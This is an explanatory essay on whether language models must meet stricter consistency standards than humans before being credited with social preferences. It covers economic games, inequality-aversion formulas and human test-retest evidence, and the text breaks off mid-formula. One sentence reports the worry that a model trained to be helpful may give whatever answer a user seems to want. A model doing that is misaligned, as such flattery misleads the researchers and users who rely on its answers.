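# Should language models have to meet consistency standards that human social preferences fail?

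## What a social preference is, and three standards for showing one

A social preference, also called an other-regarding preference, is a disposition to give weight to what other people receive, even if it means receiving less oneself. Economists represent it with a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. A purely selfish person's function includes only their own payoff. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) say a person has a social preference if the function also includes at least one other person's payoff. That payoff can have a negative weight, so envy and spite also count.

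Much of the evidence comes from small games that strangers play once, anonymously, for real money. Because the players are anonymous and won't meet again, they can't gain a reputation or a returned favour by being generous. Fehr and Charness conclude from several decades of such work that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that purely selfish people are a minority. In recent years researchers have had language models play the same games, and the models often give money away as well.

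Suppose a person gives a stranger 8 dollars out of 20 in one game and, an hour later, in a different game, keeps everything that another stranger has entrusted to her. Most observers would call her generous but inconsistent. When a language model makes the same two choices, many observers call it a mimic and say the second choice exposed it. They have some reason for suspicion, because, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, a model's generous choice may come from a general pattern it has learned for social decisions, or only from cues in that one setting. But economists had long before seen the same people behave very selfishly in some experiments and very generously in others, and the response that lasted was to build a better model of the preference.

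### Four games

The rules below follow Fehr and Charness; the sums are only examples.

| Game | Rules | Payoffs in dollars | Prediction if players care only about their own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player divides 20 and the other must accept | Giving g leaves 20 − g and g | g = 0 |
| Ultimatum game | A proposer offers s out of 20; the responder accepts or rejects | Accept: 20 − s and s. Reject: 0 and 0 | The smallest possible offer, which the responder accepts |
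| Trust game | Both start with 10; the sender passes t, the experimenter triples it, the receiver sends back r | 10 − t + r and 10 + 3t − r | r = 0, and therefore t = 0 |
| Public goods game | Four players start with 20 each and pay c into a pot; the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally | 20 − c + 0.4 × (all contributions together) | c = 0 |

In the public goods game, each dollar a player contributes returns $1.60 to the group, but only 40 cents of that goes to the contributor. Each of the four players ends with $32 if everyone contributes everything, and with $20 if nobody contributes anything.

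People depart from the last column in every one of these games. Dictators give away around 20 percent on average, and ultimatum proposers offer roughly 40 percent. These figures measure different things, because a dictator has nothing to fear from the recipient, while a proposer may offer 8 dollars out of kindness or because a responder might well reject 3. The responder's choice is easier to interpret, since rejecting any positive offer only loses money. Similarly, a sender in the trust game may simply expect to make a profit, but a receiver who sends money back has no such motive.

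### Envy and guilt in one formula

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function that became a standard tool for these games. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

A shortfall or a lead counts as zero when there is none, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The parameter α measures how strongly a player dislikes having less, which economists often call envy, and β measures how strongly a player dislikes having more, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that α is at least as large as β. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player with α = 4 who is behind is willing to give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player.

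Suppose two players split 20 dollars so that one gets 15 and the other gets 5. The gap is 10, so the richer player's utility is 15 − 10β and the poorer player's is 5 − 10α. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the richer player's utility is 12 and the poorer player's is −1.

If this division is an offer in the ultimatum game, the responder rejects it, because rejection leaves both players with nothing and a utility of 0, which is better than −1. Anyone whose α is above 0.5 will do the same. If the same person is instead a dictator with 20 dollars, each dollar she gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to her, so she keeps all of it. With the same pair of numbers, she gives a stranger nothing in one game and gives up 5 dollars to punish a stranger for a low offer in the other. Two choices that look contradictory can come from a single stable preference, so to test consistency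 fairly, researchers have to work out which choice the preference implies in each game before they count a mismatch.

Competition has the same effect on a larger scale. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, proposers make much more unequal offers and responders reject far fewer of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this happens without any change in preferences, because a responder can't prevent the inequality by refusing if a rival accepts.

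Because the formula is linear, it implies that a dictator gives either nothing or exactly half (or any amount, if β is exactly 0.5), but many real dictators give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some dictators' dislike of being ahead is probably not linear. Fehr and Charness define α differently, as the weight a player puts on the other's payoff when behind, so an envious player has a negative α in their version and a positive one in the original.

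Researchers can fit the same kind of function to a model's choices. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report a guilt parameter of 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o against a human benchmark of 0.24, and an envy parameter of 0.18 against 0.16. (Both pairs violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt.) For a player who can take 15 out of 20 or split it evenly, the even split is worth 10 under either guilt parameter. The uneven split is worth 12.6 with the human parameter, so the player takes the 15, but only 8.3 with GPT-4o's, so the player splits evenly. This calculation leaves out a third term in their estimates, for moral reasoning of the "what if everyone did this" kind. By these estimates, GPT-4o still appears more averse to being ahead than people are. Whether it actually has that aversion depends on what one means by having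 a preference.

### What "has a preference" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. This doesn't specify what must be true of an agent for it to have a preference, and researchers use the word in at least three different ways.

In the descriptive sense, an agent has a preference if its choices can be described as if they maximized some utility function. The idea goes back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumers on choices alone. His basic requirement was that someone who picks one bundle of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first. A later, more demanding version, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), applies the test to long chains of choices at different prices. Many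 philosophers think this view confuses preferences with the evidence for them, but Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that it still has considerable influence among economists. Showing a preference in this sense requires many choices, at varied prices, that do not contradict one another.

The GARP standard is also easy to satisfy. Someone who follows a printed card reading "give the other player 5 dollars and keep the rest" through a long series of dictator games will pass a GARP test perfectly, whatever the price of giving, as long as they can always afford the 5 dollars. But the card gives them no guidance for a public goods game.

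The dispositional sense is stricter. According to Guala, in *Preferences*, a preference is a disposition that produces different behaviour depending on what the agent believes, and it explains choices across many situations. Guala's example is two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli but have different preferences. One prefers it, while the other prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. The same problem arises with public goods. A man who pays nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair may hate Christmas fairs, or he may want the fair but expect nobody else to pay. Cooperation is just as ambiguous. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, observe that it can come from concern for the partner, a calculated exchange of favours, or a mistaken belief about what the partner will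 do.

Evidence for a disposition therefore has to come from varying the conditions. Experimenters change the costs, the benefits and what the player believes, and see whether behaviour changes systematically, in ways that earlier choices predicted. Such a disposition doesn't require a human mind. Guala attributes preferences to hermit crabs because crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. A preference doesn't require a single mechanism either. A man who once got sick from pepperoni pizza may avoid it by gut feeling one week, by deliberation the next and by habit after that, but throughout he prefers not to eat it.

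In the causal sense, a preference is a state inside the agent that causes the choice. Dietrich and List (2016) defend a view of this kind in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They regard preferences as real but not directly observable, much like electrons, and see no principled reason to limit the evidence to choices when verbal reports and physiological measurements might also be relevant. They take preferences to be psychological states and don't want to replace them with brain processes. Theories disagree about how much inner structure such a state needs, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, order theories of desire on this basis. Some require only the right pattern of behaviour, while representational theories require internal states with the right content and causal role. Most of the theories they survey do not make consciousness a condition, so one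 can investigate whether a model has social preferences without settling whether it is conscious.

The causal sense is unusually testable in language models. Zhang and colleagues altered selected internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and the amount it gave in the dictator game rose or fell accordingly. No one can do this to a human subject with similar precision.

### How a language model comes to choose

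In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing includes a great deal about fairness and sharing, as well as economics textbooks and papers that explain the dictator game and report what people did in it.

Later training pushes the model towards behaviour its developers approve of. In the classical method, as Chen and colleagues describe it, a second model learns to predict which answers human evaluators prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first. Developers also use written principles, feedback from other AI systems and rule-based rewards. An evaluator might well approve of an even split, whether or not anything in the model gives weight to the recipient. Whoever runs an experiment may also add a persona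 prompt, an instruction telling the model what character or priorities to adopt.

When the model answers, it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. Suppose the only possible tokens are "share", which scores 2, and "keep", which scores 1. The model shares 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, and always as the temperature approaches zero. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, drawing it token by token in the same way. A hundred runs of one model with one prompt are therefore a hundred draws from a single player, rather than answers from a hundred people. Unless the experimenter includes the earlier game in the prompt, the model has no record of it in the next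 game.

Economists have long used a formula of the same form to describe human choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the model's procedure is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total, with temperature setting the size of the noise. A utility description is therefore always available for any single prompt, so finding one tells us very little. Testing is needed to learn whether the same utilities hold when the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster tested this on investment choices and found that models ranked the options consistently but could value an option differently if it moved to another place in the list.

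### Three standards of evidence

How good does the evidence have to be before a model gets credit for a social preference? Three answers are in play.

Under the human-benchmark standard, a model needs to be only as consistent as people are. The best reason for this standard is that people's choices agree only weakly from game to game and shift with wording. If people still count as having social preferences, the same inconsistency cannot by itself show that a model lacks them. Millière and Rathkopf make the related point in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that incidental features of a task can hide an ability a model has, so a failure can be reinterpreted just as a success can.

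The stricter standard requires a model to be more consistent than people. The best reason for this is that training can produce human-looking choices without the preference behind them, so the same choice is weaker evidence of a preference when it comes from a model. Ibrahim and Cheng make the general point in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) that models, unlike humans, can quickly become good at a behavioural test without a matching gain in general ability. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) raises another worry, that a model trained to be helpful may give the answer its user seems to want.

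The different-test standard requires a different kind of evidence, such as unfamiliar games or interventions on the model's internals. The best reason for it is that if training can supply the right answers to familiar games, we can't tell where the answers come from, even if the model is perfectly consistent in those games. Chen and colleagues consider a firm that adds a layer to its model that recognises the standard games and plays them fairly. They would test the model with payoffs, wordings and settings that the evaluators have held back.

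Suppose a model's giving in the dictator game predicts how much it returns in the trust game about as poorly as people's giving does. The model passes under the human-benchmark standard and fails under the stricter one. Someone who holds the different-test standard would want to see the model play a game it cannot have read about before judging it either way.

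## The same people in four games

For a long time economists had little evidence on how well a person's choice in one game predicts the same person's choice in another, because most of them recruited new players for each game and compared the averages. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games in one session to test Fehr and Schmidt's formula on individuals. They planned to measure a person's envy (α) in one game and guilt (β) in another, then see whether the two numbers predicted what that person did elsewhere.

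72 people took part, none of them economists. The games were:

- an ultimatum game over £20, in which each person made an offer and also stated, for every whole-pound offer from 0 to 20, whether they would accept it
- a modified dictator game, which was a list of 21 choices between taking £20 and leaving the other player nothing, or an equal division that started at £0 each and rose to £20 each
- a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect and the second sees the first's choice before moving (two cooperators get £14 each, two defectors get £10 each, and a lone defector gets £17 and leaves the cooperator £7)
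- a public goods game for two, in which each player has £10 and every pound in the pot pays 70 pence to both of them

Where a game had two roles, everyone played both. Nobody learned the results until the end, so players couldn't react to each other. The experimenters then paid for only one game, drawn at random, so players couldn't even out their earnings across games. As a group, they behaved much like players in earlier experiments. On average, they offered 40 percent in the ultimatum game and put 47 percent of their money into the pot.

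### From two choices to two numbers

Take an invented player who rejects £3 in the ultimatum game but accepts £4. Somewhere between the two is an offer s at which she doesn't care whether she accepts. Blanco and colleagues use the midpoint, so s = 3.5. Accepting s leaves her behind by 20 − 2s, and rejecting gives her a utility of 0. At the point of indifference the two are equal:

s − α(20 − 2s) = 0, so α = s / (2(10 − s)) = 3.5 / 13 ≈ 0.27

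In the modified dictator game she prefers £20 for herself to £9 each, but prefers £10 each to £20 for herself. Her point of indifference, x, is therefore about 9.5. Taking the £20 puts her ahead by 20, which costs her 20β in guilt, while an equal division costs her no guilt at all:

20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20 = 1 − 9.5/20 = 0.525

An ordinary dictator game couldn't have produced this second number, because under the linear formula a player's choice in that game only shows whether β is above or below 0.5.

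These two numbers imply how she should make her other choices. When she makes an offer in the ultimatum game, each pound she gives up narrows her lead by two pounds, which is worth £1.05 to her, so she should offer half the money, whatever she expects the responder to do. As second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, she should repay cooperation, because cooperating is worth 14 to her and defecting is worth 17 − 10 × 0.525 = 11.75. In the public goods game, a pound in the pot costs her 30 pence and narrows any lead by a pound, so she should match whatever she expects the other player to put in. Her first move in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on her expectations. If she knew that 41 of the 61 people in the room had enough guilt to repay her, cooperating would be worth about 10.8 to her and defecting 10.

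### What people did

Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 people who had no single switching point in one of the two lists, which left 61. Envy and guilt both varied widely among them, with almost no correlation between the two. It was −0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people rank in the same order on both. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a positive correlation and that nobody's guilt exceeds their envy, but guilt exceeded envy for 23 of the 61.

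The table below lists four predictions alongside the results. The two middle columns compare totals, and the last two show who made the choice.

| Prediction | People who should make the choice | People who made it | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game if β is above 0.5 | at least 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Pays nothing into the pot if β is below 0.3 | at least 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
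| Defects on a cooperator if β is below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperates as first mover if α is below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half, which the formula can't explain at any β. The last row assumes that first movers know how many people have a β above 0.3, which is 41 of the 61, and expect all of them to repay cooperation. Only 23 people actually repaid it.)

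In the first row, the totals agree well. The formula implies at least 33 equal offers and there were 29, a gap that chance easily explains. But 15 of the 33 people who should have offered half offered less, and 11 people whose guilt didn't require an equal offer made one anyway. The two groups nearly cancel in the total. The same thing happens in the public goods game. Seventeen people contributed nothing, close to the predicted 20, but the formula had predicted this for only seven of them.

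A theory can therefore predict a group's overall behavior correctly and still be wrong about its members. If half of a group gives money away in one game and half gives money away in another, a theory that predicts "half" both times matches the totals, even if no one gave in both games. Similarly, a language model that gives the average human amount in each of the four games matches the human averages, but this doesn't test whether its choices are consistent.

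The 11 equal offers in the table from people with less guilt don't contradict the formula, because enough responders in this sample turned down low offers that even someone with no guilt would have earned the most, on average, by offering half. The 15 low offers from people with more guilt do contradict it, because the formula predicts that those people would offer half however they expected responders to react.

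For second moves in the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern reverses. Nearly twice as many people defected on a cooperator as the formula predicts, so it fails to predict the group's overall behavior. But it helps identify who defected, since 80 percent of the people with low guilt did, against 54 percent of the rest. The correlation between guilt and repaying cooperation was 0.341, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a group of this size. The second-move prediction is also the only one in the table that determines everyone's choice without a guess about what another player will do.

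### Several motives in one formula

The decisions were still somewhat related, so the data don't support the conclusion that people choose more or less at random. Blanco and colleagues correlated all six decisions with one another, and the 15 correlations range from −0.03 to 0.49, with an average of about 0.21. People who repaid cooperation tended to make higher ultimatum offers (0.49) and larger contributions to the pot (0.41). Twenty people also behaved the same way throughout. Nine of them offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, and eleven did none of these things. Based on the group totals, only about eight people would have shown one of these patterns if the four decisions had been unrelated.

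Blanco and colleagues think the formula works for groups because it can stand in for different motives in different games, but that the same person may not have all of those motives to the same degree. In the modified dictator game the other player has done nothing, so only a concern about the division itself can matter. A second mover whose partner has just cooperated may also want to return the favour. Someone can care a lot about returning favours and very little about unequal divisions, so a single β can't describe both.

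Expectations matter as well. People who repaid cooperation were also more likely to cooperate first (0.43). Inequality aversion, if anything, implies the opposite. A simpler explanation is that people who would repay trust expect others to do the same. In that case, part of what looks like inconsistent preference is a difference in belief, as with Guala's two pizza-eaters.

Blanco and colleagues say it may be a matter of taste whether a person with several specific motives has an unstable preference or several stable ones. The distinction matters a good deal, though, for anyone who wants to hold a language model to the same test. A particular two-number description of each person failed here, and a player can fail that test and still have quite regular social preferences of some other kind. Blanco and colleagues also say their test may be very demanding.

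### Evidence that people are more stable than this

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions, mostly by collecting more choices from each person or by recruiting many more people.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave Swiss university students 117 choices between two divisions of money, and gave them the same 117 choices again three months later. In some of these the other player had first done something kind or unkind. The researchers didn't decide in advance what types of people to look for. They fitted a statistical model that sorted the students into groups with similar preferences, and three groups gave the cleanest sorting:

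| Type | Share | Would pay, to change the other's payoff by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents to raise it when ahead, 19 cents to raise it when behind |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents to raise it when ahead, 7 cents to raise it when behind |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | 78 cents to lower it when behind |

Three months later, 76 percent of the 160 students in the analysis fell into the same type as before. If students had fallen into types of these sizes at random, about 42 percent would have landed in the same type twice.

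The types also helped predict behaviour in a new setting. The students played ten trust games in which they could keep everything or give up some of it to give the person who had trusted them a good return. Age, personality, income and similar facts explained 5.9 percent of the variation in who honoured that trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9 percent, and estimating separate preferences for every student added only another 2.5 points. This is a much better result than any in Blanco and colleagues' data, although the comparison probably overstates the types' predictive power somewhat. The cost of honouring trust rose from one game to the next, and the type-based predictions accounted for this, while a student's age and personality stayed the same. Some of the improvement may just reflect that everyone honours trust less when it costs more.

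People of the smallest type, who dislike being behind but don't otherwise care about others, honoured trust at a cost to themselves about as often as the moderate altruists did, although under the model they should never do so. Only 56.5 percent of the students in this group at the second session had been in it at the first.

In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) contrast their results with those of Blanco and colleagues. They drew on a large sample of the Danish population and measured preferences with 14 choices between an equal division and an unequal one. The same people had played a public goods game more than a year earlier. Among the 650 people whose 14 choices didn't contradict one another, the contributions predicted from those choices correlated with actual contributions, and were a better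 predictor of them than any of 21 other variables, including education, IQ and personality. The coefficient, which Hedegaard and colleagues interpret as a partial correlation, was between 0.15 and 0.21, depending on which other variables the analysis included. People the test classified as generous when ahead were also more likely to honour trust in a trust game.

The two studies seem to have found a link of about the same size between social preferences and contributions, but only Hedegaard and colleagues had enough participants to distinguish it from chance. Their predictions draw on beliefs as well as preferences, because they use what each person said they expected the others to contribute. A simpler analysis in the same paper uses only whether a person is generous when ahead. Such people contributed about 4 or 5 kroner more out of 50, and without further controls this explained around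 2 percent of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15. In Blanco and colleagues' data, the correlation between guilt and public goods contributions was 0.13. With their 61 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, while 0.08 is enough with Hedegaard and colleagues' 650.

(Hedegaard and colleagues also note that giving in a standard dictator game did not correlate well with behaviour in their other games. That is awkward for anyone who treats the dictator game as the basic test of generosity.)

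A third line of work starts from the idea that people differ in one broad tendency to cooperate. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand named this tendency the "cooperative phenotype" in 2014. According to Hedegaard and colleagues' summary, they reported that prosocial behaviour correlated across five games, including a dictator game. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States and again found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time.

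A later replication may explain why envy and guilt were unrelated in the four-game experiment. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* reduced behaviour across a large set of games to two general preferences, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Turning down a low ultimatum offer punishes the proposer at one's own expense. If willingness to punish is a separate trait, there is no reason to expect α, which comes from those refusals, to predict how much someone shares.

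Still, the favourable studies disagree about which stable types exist. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type and none that dislikes inequality in both directions. In the Danish sample, 20 percent were selfish and 23 percent disliked inequality in both directions. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that the difference in inequality aversion may arise because they tested only students. The Danish test also sorts people into categories that the researchers defined beforehand, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods.

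### How noise hides a correlation

A person who gives £6 today might have given £5 or £8 in a slightly different mood. If someone's choice in a game doesn't predict very well what they'll choose when they play it again, it can hardly predict what they'll choose in a different game.

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, followed people in the United States for four years, starting with 1,009 of them. Their main tool was the SVO Slider Measure (SVO stands for social value orientation), in which a person makes six decisions about how to divide points with a stranger. The researchers average the points that the person keeps and the points that the stranger gets, subtract 50 from each, and turn the ratio into an angle:

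angle = arctan((average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50))

Someone who keeps 85 points on average and gives 70 has an angle of arctan(20/35), or about 30 degrees. Anything between about 22 and 57 degrees counts as prosocial. People's angles at the start correlated at 0.64 with their angles two years later and at 0.58 after four years. In other studies that Frei and colleagues cite, scores on full personality questionnaires were more stable, with four-year correlations of 0.64 to 0.74 for the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.81 for the Dark Factor, a broad tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' expense. Behavior in single games was less stable, with two-year correlations of only 0.45 for giving in the dictator game and 0.33 for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

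Psychologists call the correlation between a measure and its own repetition its reliability. Low reliability shrinks every correlation the measure takes part in, according to a standard formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose generosity in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma have a true correlation of 0.6, and their measures have the two reliabilities given above. The square root of 0.45 × 0.33 is 0.385, so a researcher who measures each game once will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.385 = 0.23. Even if the two dispositions were identical, the observed correlation would be no higher than 0.385.

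Now suppose the researcher has everyone play each game ten times and averages the results. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k measurements is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single measurement. With ten plays, the reliability is 0.89 for the dictator game and 0.83 for the prisoner's dilemma, and the observed correlation rises to 0.52 even though the people haven't changed.

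An observed value of 0.23 is close to the average in Blanco and colleagues' experiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the true figure there was 0.6. Some people really do change over two years, and a two-year retest counts that change as noise. Blanco and colleagues' players made all of their choices within an hour, so the reliabilities were probably higher. If both were 0.7, a true correlation of only 0.33 would be enough to produce 0.23. The correction also does nothing for a correlation that is zero to begin with. (With 61 people, an observed −0.03 between envy and guilt is compatible with anything from about −0.28 to 0.22, so a weak link could still be there.)

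Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), in *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, argue that this kind of noise explains many of the disappointing results in the field. They compare measuring someone's prosociality with a single round of one game to grading a student on one multiple-choice question. In one experiment they review, people played 16 versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different stakes and payoffs. The average correlation between two versions was 0.36, and the full set of 16 had a reliability of 0.90, which is what the formula for averages gives.

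Agreement between different games was lower. Five games in which cooperation increases the total payoff correlated at 0.31 on average. Including a dictator game and an ultimatum game lowered the average to 0.22, close to the figure from Blanco and colleagues' 15 pairs. Haesevoets and colleagues prefer to leave those two games out, because giving in a dictator game moves money from one person to another without increasing the total. That distinction is reasonable, but both games are part of the standard evidence for social preferences, so the lower figure is more relevant here.

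Averaging removes random error, but it also removes real differences in how a person acts from one situation to the next. Someone who always shares with strangers and never forgives a slight behaves in a regular pattern that an overall niceness score will hide.

### Outside the laboratory

If games measure a real disposition, they should also help predict how people behave outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same participants play several games, gave them several chances to act socially outside the laboratory, and asked them about their past behaviour. Participants' choices in the games poorly explained both what they did outside the laboratory and the past behaviour they reported.

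Four years later, one of the two worked with a different co-author to test whether measurement error was the cause. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), people reconstructed their days for two weeks, which produced a record of many prosocial acts for each person, and played three games on seven occasions. The games again had a low correlation with any single act. As the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds, the games predicted prosocial behavior much better, and statistical methods that allow for measurement error improved the predictions further.

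Haesevoets and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played eight versions each of three games and reported everyday behaviour such as donating blood, giving to charity and volunteering. One round of a public goods game correlated at 0.15 on average with one kind of everyday behaviour. When the researchers averaged both the rounds and the behaviours, the correlation rose to 0.28. For the prisoner's dilemma it rose from 0.11 to 0.28, but for a game about how much to take from a shared resource it rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, so averaging doesn't always help much. Participants who like to look generous may also have exaggerated the everyday behaviour they reported.

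All such comparisons are complicated by the fact that nobody has settled which everyday behaviour a game ought to predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out that researchers can easily dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to capture that behaviour, or justify a success with an analogy they thought of afterwards. Earlier researchers had connected these games to activities as remote as fishing for shrimp and registering books in a library. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals that used the games and found that 34 named some real-world setting. The most common category, social and household interactions, appeared in only about a third of those 34. They then surveyed experimental economists and found broadly similar expectations, which provide at least a starting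 point for a fairer test.

### The human benchmark

These results give the human-benchmark standard some actual numbers.

| What researchers compared | Correlation among people |
|---|---|
| Envy and guilt, from one list of choices each (Blanco and colleagues) | −0.03 |
| Two single decisions from four games, average pair (Blanco and colleagues) | about 0.21 |
| Single choices in two different games, average pair, dictator and ultimatum games included (Haesevoets and colleagues) | 0.22 |
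| The same dictator game two years apart (Frei and colleagues) | 0.45 |
| The six-decision SVO Slider Measure two years apart (Frei and colleagues) | 0.64 |
| One game choice and one kind of everyday behaviour (Haesevoets and colleagues) | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Averaged game choices and averaged everyday behaviour (Haesevoets and colleagues) | 0.12 to 0.28 |

People are modestly consistent from one single choice to another, and considerably more consistent when researchers average over many choices. For some pairs of decisions, researchers detect no consistency. Economists credit most people with social preferences on this evidence, and most of the studies behind it excluded the least consistent participants beforehand. Blanco and colleagues dropped 15 percent of their participants, and Hedegaard and colleagues' main analysis leaves out 27 percent of the people who made decisions.

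All of these figures describe differences between people, so a single model can't have such a score. A researcher has to test many models, or one model under many persona prompts, and see whether those that give more in one game also give more in the next. The amount of averaging also has to match. If a researcher averages a hundred runs per game for each model and finds a correlation of 0.25 across models, similar to the human figure for single choices, the models are probably less consistent than people, because the averaging has removed most of the noise that lowers the human figure.

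## The same language models in several games

The human statistic is a correlation across people, so researchers need a substitute when they study a single model. Repeated runs don't provide one, because a model's 17th dictator game and its 17th trust game are independent draws. Across a hundred such pairs, the correlation will be about zero however stable the model's preferences are.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, ask whether a model is more like an individual or a population. If it is like an individual, researchers can't validate a test on it, because validation requires differences between individuals. They treated each of three OpenAI models as a population and collected about 400 sets of answers to two personality questionnaires from each. One model answered several questions identically every time, so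 they couldn't analyse its answers. The other two models' answers varied but didn't group into the traits that the questionnaires measure in people.

### Substitutes for a correlation across people

One substitute is to treat each model as a single subject and correlate choices in different games across models. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) play six games in groups of ten. In one game everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a high number is the cooperative choice. In another, players take from a shared pool, so a high number is the selfish choice. Several small models chose nearly the maximum in both. They also contributed roughly 9 tokens a round towards a target that needed only about 1 from each player.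 The simplest explanation is that these models favour high numbers, which makes them look cooperative in one game and selfish in another. A sample with many such models can show a strong correlation between two games even if none of them gives any weight to what others receive.

It is also unclear what population such a sample represents, a problem that *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises for all statistical work of this kind. Models from one developer share much of their training, so 41 models amount to fewer than 41 independent subjects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who test only a few models to describe those models rather than generalise to others. Because a correlation only compares models with one another, it can also be high even if every model is far less generous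 in the second game than in the first.

Researchers can instead give one model many persona prompts and correlate its choices in different games across those prompts. This tests a single model, but it mostly measures how well the model carries an instruction from one game to the next. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots from the winter of 2023–24 played trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or no persona. The persona mattered more than the chatbot or the version of the game. Chatbots with the selfish persona also trusted less and returned less than the human comparison group, which consisted of the people who had given least in a dictator game.

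Extreme personas inflate the correlation between a model's behavior in different games. Suppose that in each game, the weight a model puts on the other player's payoff equals the weight its persona prescribes plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the personas prescribe weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation between two games is about 0.88. If they prescribe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.23, even though the model is equally inconsistent in both cases.

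The remaining option is to fit a preference formula to a model's choices in one game and use it to predict the same model's choices in another. This tests one model directly and can reveal a general shift that a correlation would miss. But the prediction may fail because the formula leaves out a motive, as it probably did for Blanco and colleagues' players. It may also succeed for some reason other than a preference, such as a habit of picking high numbers in both games.

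### One formula for two kinds of task

Abels and colleagues combined fitted preferences with persona prompts. They tested Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. These models are small enough for a research group to run on its own machines, but much stronger models exist.

Each model did two kinds of task. The first was a set of 15 preference instruments, one-off choices of the sort economists and psychologists use to measure what people value. In six of them, including the SVO Slider Measure and some of Bruhin and colleagues' choices, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. The other nine measure how much money the model would give up for an environmental cause.

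The second kind of task was a social dilemma with a partner, lasting one to five rounds, with 10 new tokens for each player in every round. There were three:

- a public goods game, in which each token a player contributes returns part of its value to that player and part to the partner
- a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players risk losing some of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold
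- a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both players draw on a shared stock that yields less as they draw more and can collapse

The partner is a script that follows a rule given in the prompt, such as "always contribute 5" or "copy the other player's last choice". The model therefore doesn't have to guess what the partner will do, which removes one of the main complications in the human results. Choices also help or harm the environment by an amount given in the prompt.

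Abels and colleagues describe both kinds of task with one utility function:

U = { m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between the payoffs) + e × environmental outcome } / 10

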